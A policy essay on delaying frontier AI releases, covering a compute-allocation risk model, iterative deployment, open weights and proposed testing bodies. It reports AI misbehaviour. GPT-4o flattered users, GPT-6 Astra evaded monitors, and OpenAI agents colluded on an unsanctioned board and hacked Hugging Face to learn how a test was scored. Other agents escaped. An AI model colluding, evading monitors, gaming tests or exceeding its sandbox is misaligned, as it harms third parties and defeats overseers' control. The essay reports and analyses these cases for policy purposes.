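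But a waiting period can be useful even if it hardly delays anything, because testers may find a fault before employees rely on the model. According to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, METR had seven days with an early version of GPT-4.5. A 60-day wait would give testers more than eight times as long.

These limits fail if a company can break them on computers that nobody monitors. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) therefore proposes that companies begin by reporting how they use all their computing power and letting auditors check the figures.

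### How much risk extra safety research might remove

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to quantify the benefit by modeling a lab that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. At "full speed" the shares are 50%, 5% and 45%. The lab takes 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts, and the chance that people lose control of AI during that time is 75%. The 18 months and the 75% come from an example by the AI Futures Project.

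The danger per month is

[h(F) + k(F) × speed of progress] × e^(−S)

Here F is the capability of the lab's best model, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. The term h(F) is the danger of having a model of that capability for a month, and k(F) is the danger of each step to a stronger one. S is the extra safety knowledge gained since the start. The total danger over the whole period is H, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A 75% chance corresponds to an H of 1.39.

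If s is the percentage of computing power spent on safety, the lab gains

0.086 × (½ + ½ × √(s/5))

units of safety knowledge a month. Half of the usual learning needs no dedicated computing power, and the other half has diminishing returns, so doubling safety's share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only a fifth.

Gan then looks for the policies that reduce the risk most while customers lose no more than 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received over the 18 months. The policies below take all the extra computing power from customers.

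| Safety research's share | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 5% throughout (full speed) | 75.0% |
| 14.8% throughout | 57.7% |
| 25.8% early on, then 5% | 52.1% |
| More than a third at first, falling in steps to 5% | 51.0% |

The policy with a single switch reduces later danger by building extra knowledge early. The lab spends 25.8% on safety until F reaches 0.3, which takes about 12 months because research starts slowly. During that time, learning is about 64% faster than usual, so the lab gains an extra 0.086 × 0.64 × 12 ≈ 0.66 units of knowledge. This multiplies all later danger by e^(−0.66) ≈ 0.52.

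At full speed, the total danger H is 1.39, of which 0.16 comes before the switch and 1.22 after it. The extra knowledge cuts these to about 0.11 and 0.63, so H falls to about 0.74 and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−0.74) ≈ 52%.

Spending on safety research early works better because the knowledge reduces more of the later danger. Customers also give up less, since the lab has less computing power and weaker models to offer them at that stage.

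None of these policies delays a model, because capability research keeps its 50%. The fall from 75% to 51% therefore supports moving computing power to safety research, but provides little evidence about whether release should wait.

Gan does find cases in which capability research should also give up computing power. Slowing this research delays the point when the lab finishes it and can use that computing power to serve customers. The delay harms customers less if they couldn't use the computing power anyway, or if capability research has such a large share that a small cut barely slows it. In the model, the second condition holds when that share is above 64%. According to Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026, at least 73% of its spending on computing went to uses other than serving paying customers, but that figure also includes free users and the company's internal use.

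The 75% starting risk is an assumption, and the model provides no way to test it. If the starting risk is 25% instead, the best policy paid for by customers lowers it to 14%. H falls by about half in both cases, from 1.39 to 0.71 when the starting risk is 75% and from 0.29 to 0.15 when it is 25%.

The benefit of safety research is also an assumption. Gan assumed that a 12-month pause at the start, with safety work continuing, would cut the risk from 75% to 40%. Those percentages are the AI Futures Project's judgement, and Gan chose to apply them to a pause. If the lab learned only a tenth as much from research and the starting risk were still 75%, the policy with a single switch would reduce the risk to about 73% instead of 52%.

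The baseline also assumes that safety knowledge never loses its value as models become stronger. This is doubtful, since GPT-6 Astra sometimes evaded monitors that OpenAI was relying on. The assumption that the danger ends after 18 months matters even more. When Gan let the danger continue beyond that point, a policy with fixed shares and the same cost to customers left a 99% chance of catastrophe.

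Finally, the model includes only one lab and no rival that reacts, and it assumes that auditors can distinguish safety research from capability research. The only harm it counts is a permanent loss of human control, so the pharmacy chain's supplier can't use it to decide how long to test for wrong doses.

### Release as a way of finding faults

OpenAI has long defended "iterative deployment", which means releasing models in small steps and learning from how people use them. In *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), the company argued that laboratory tests can't predict every use or abuse of a model, and that society needs time to adjust to more capable AI.

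Public use reveals faults that tests miss. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and users soon noticed that ChatGPT had begun to flatter them and praise bad decisions. OpenAI started to withdraw the update after three days. This example only partly supports early release, though. OpenAI later wrote that some of its expert testers had thought the model felt slightly off before release, but the company had gone ahead because other results looked good.

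Use has helped less with other faults. It has not led to a complete fix for prompt injection, and the lawsuits against Character.ai came only after the alleged harm to teenagers. Ordinary use may also never reveal a backdoor.

Learning from use therefore works best for faults that many people notice quickly and that the company can reverse. The think tank CFG agrees that some dangers appear only once a system is in use, but argues that if tests before release can't find these dangers, regulators should step in before development starts.

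Another safety argument for early release concerns what developers do with unreleased models. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* advises against holding back a finished model unless its developer also slows development and internal use. A company can use an unreleased model to build the next one. If the first model has harmful goals, it may pass them on, and a safety test of its successor could come too late.

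While a release waits, the public falls behind the company's own staff. Anthropic's staff were using Claude Mythos from 24 February 2026, more than three months before the company released a model of the same class for general use. A gap like this leaves governments and outside researchers less time to react and concentrates power in the company. The author would prefer companies to release their most capable models before using them to automate AI research.

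Release would also give the models to criminals and competitors. The author accepts that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term, and that the biggest drawback of release may be that other developers use the model to speed up their own research. For the models of mid-2026, the author still thought the benefits of release outweighed the drawbacks, but was "far from confident".

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) supports the point that a model can cause harm even when it is only used internally. Employees can misuse a model, a misaligned model can do damage inside the company, and thieves can steal a model's weights.

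### The break-in at Hugging Face

People on both sides of the argument cite the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. METR's investigation found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored.

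Amodei sees the incident as a reason to slow down. The damage was small, but he fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His forecast depends on abilities growing quickly while safety barely improves. That is possible, but the incident is evidence only of the faults.

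Critics of release delays emphasize that the attack happened during a test. Hugging Face would still have been hacked even if the public launch had been a year away. A delay before internal use might not have prevented the attack either, because proposals like annawang's allow safety testing during the delay. Better isolation and monitoring would have addressed the problem more directly.

The break-in also fits the argument for learning from experience, although Hugging Face had not agreed to be involved. OpenAI called it a "warning shot", and a smaller failure now may prevent a larger one later. Companies did react. OpenAI later paused training after another escape by its agents, and *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported a partial pause at Anthropic.

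California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). If the state wins, companies will have a financial reason to be careful with models they haven't released. AI Futures Notes worried that legal liability would delay public releases but not affect internal use, on the grounds that internal use causes no direct harm. Whatever the court decides, the break-in shows that internal use can cause direct harm.

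### Can ordinary institutions keep up?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that AI will change society fast enough to require special measures to slow it down. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish progress in AI methods from the slower work of building useful products and getting people to rely on them. They cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Hospitals and other high-risk users adopt AI especially slowly, partly because regulations already apply to them. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society resilient, with many separate defences, than try to control who has powerful models.

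The events of 2026 support only part of this. Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on computing and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, four times the $1.39 billion it had spent in the same three months of 2025, and the company says demand has historically exceeded its capacity. So businesses are buying AI quickly, although these figures don't measure how much they depend on it.

US officials also reacted within months when they became worried about hacking. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that they restricted models twice in the summer of 2026, first Anthropic's Fable and Mythos and then OpenAI's GPT-5.6. This shows that institutions can act fast, but Axios describes these restrictions as improvised regulation.

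The argument from slow adoption is weakest inside AI companies. A hospital may take years to approve an agent, but the company that built it can run a thousand copies the same afternoon. The attack on Hugging Face by AI agents didn't depend on anyone adopting them first.

Institutions that are slow to adopt technology are also slow to repair it, as the continued use of pickle files shows. For example, a hospital cautious enough to avoid adopting a faulty model may also be too cautious to replace one it already uses.

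Some proposals treat existing and future AI differently. The think tank IFP wants governments to prepare for the dangers of automated AI research while slowing the spread of existing AI as little as possible. This would preserve most of the benefits Narayanan and Kapoor expect, but it would do little about faults already in products.

### Rivals and open models

If American companies wait, Chinese ones may overtake them. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) replies that America's main advantage is having about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, rather than a few months' lead in research. As AI does more of the research, that computing power can increasingly substitute for extra researchers.

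Lifland and colleagues add that a slowdown in the United States would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have less to copy. These companies learn from American models through distillation and could steal American weights or methods.

Parrack considers what might go wrong. The export controls that limit China's access to chips could fail, or China could pool its computing power while American companies compete. America's nine-to-one advantage would then depend on how well its companies cooperate. If five of them shared the nine units equally, each would have 1.8, less than twice as much as a pooled Chinese project with one unit.

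Open-weight models limit what a single company can achieve by waiting. Hugging Face's autumn survey put Chinese models two to five months behind closed ones. If a company holds back a model for 90 days and the gap is only two months, an open model of similar ability may come out first, and anyone will be able to remove its refusals.

A short delay can still help if defenders use it to secure their software, as Anthropic intended with Mythos. It may also slow the development of open models, because some of their developers distil closed models and can't do so without access to them. The size of this effect depends on how much of their progress comes from distillation.

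### Testing as a condition of release

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wants a new American body to test the most capable models before release. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he models it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices stockbrokers under government supervision. Companies would provide most of its funding, and the board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers.

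At first, companies would share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body would define a "frontier" model by its scores on regularly updated tests of ability, and could exempt all models below that level. If the danger were serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown.

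Hassabis hoped to have the watchdog he proposed working by the end of 2026, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). By September, leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing how to create one. Rubio-Licht reports that OpenAI also backed the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that would require leading companies to let outside evaluators work inside them.

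Some critics expect such rules to overreach. The investor David Sacks accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences. Amodei replied that the effect of regulation depends on its content, and that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down the leading companies (Fortune, 2026). Hassabis's exemption partly addresses the same objection, because a small company with a weaker model would not have to take the tests.

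Other critics think the industry would end up controlling its own inspectors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes Amodei is sincere but notes that his proposals suit Anthropic. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf answers that those supervisors are there because the law requires it and the government can impose heavy fines. Evaluators without such backing, who earn far less than the staff around them, would probably apply for jobs at the company they inspect.

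The body Hassabis proposes would avoid part of this problem once its tests became mandatory, but it would still depend on industry funding. A fixed fee on every large developer would be safer than contributions a company could withdraw after a bad result.

Thirty days is longer than outside testers have often had. It is enough time for automated attacks, but not for slow laboratory trials or for finding faults that appear only after months of use. Hassabis wants companies to work with the body to repair serious weaknesses after release, which is feasible as long as they still control the model.

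### When a release cannot be undone

A company can withdraw a faulty model from its own servers, as OpenAI did with the flattering version of GPT-4o, but it can't recall published weights or the models derived from them. Waiting for safety research is therefore more valuable when a company plans to publish a model's weights.

Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of having a serious fault, which would cause one unit of harm a month across all the products built on it. Another month of testing would reveal the fault, but users would lose one unit of benefit. Without that month, the fault would go unnoticed until three months after release.

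If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can replace it at that point. The expected harm is 10% × 3 = 0.3 units, so another month of testing isn't worthwhile. If the developer has instead published the weights and the repair reaches only a quarter of the products, the others go on causing harm for another 21 months. This adds 0.75 × 21 ≈ 16 units, bringing the total to about 19. The expected harm is then 10% × 19 = 1.9 units, and the developer should wait.

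A developer can also start with access through an interface and publish the weights later, which lets it learn from real use while it can still withdraw the model. OpenAI staged the release of GPT-2 differently in 2019, publishing larger and larger versions over nine months while watching for misuse.

Even a long trial on the developer's servers would not show what happens to a model after its weights are public. Customers who use the model through an interface can't remove its refusals, merge it with another model or compress it. The developer would have to make and test such versions itself before publishing the weights. For example, it could fine-tune a few copies on everyday data to see how easily the model loses its refusals.

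Derived models are also a problem for Hassabis's plan. A fine-tuned copy of a frontier model would usually score about as well as the original, so it would count as a frontier model too. If a base model had 1,000 such copies and the standards body could test 20 at a time for 30 days each, testing them all would take more than four years. The body would have to leave most of the testing to the copies' own developers.

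A company can reverse a release if it keeps the model's weights private and nobody steals them. Stolen weights are as hard to recall as published ones, so a company that can't protect its weights has reason to wait before it even trains the model.
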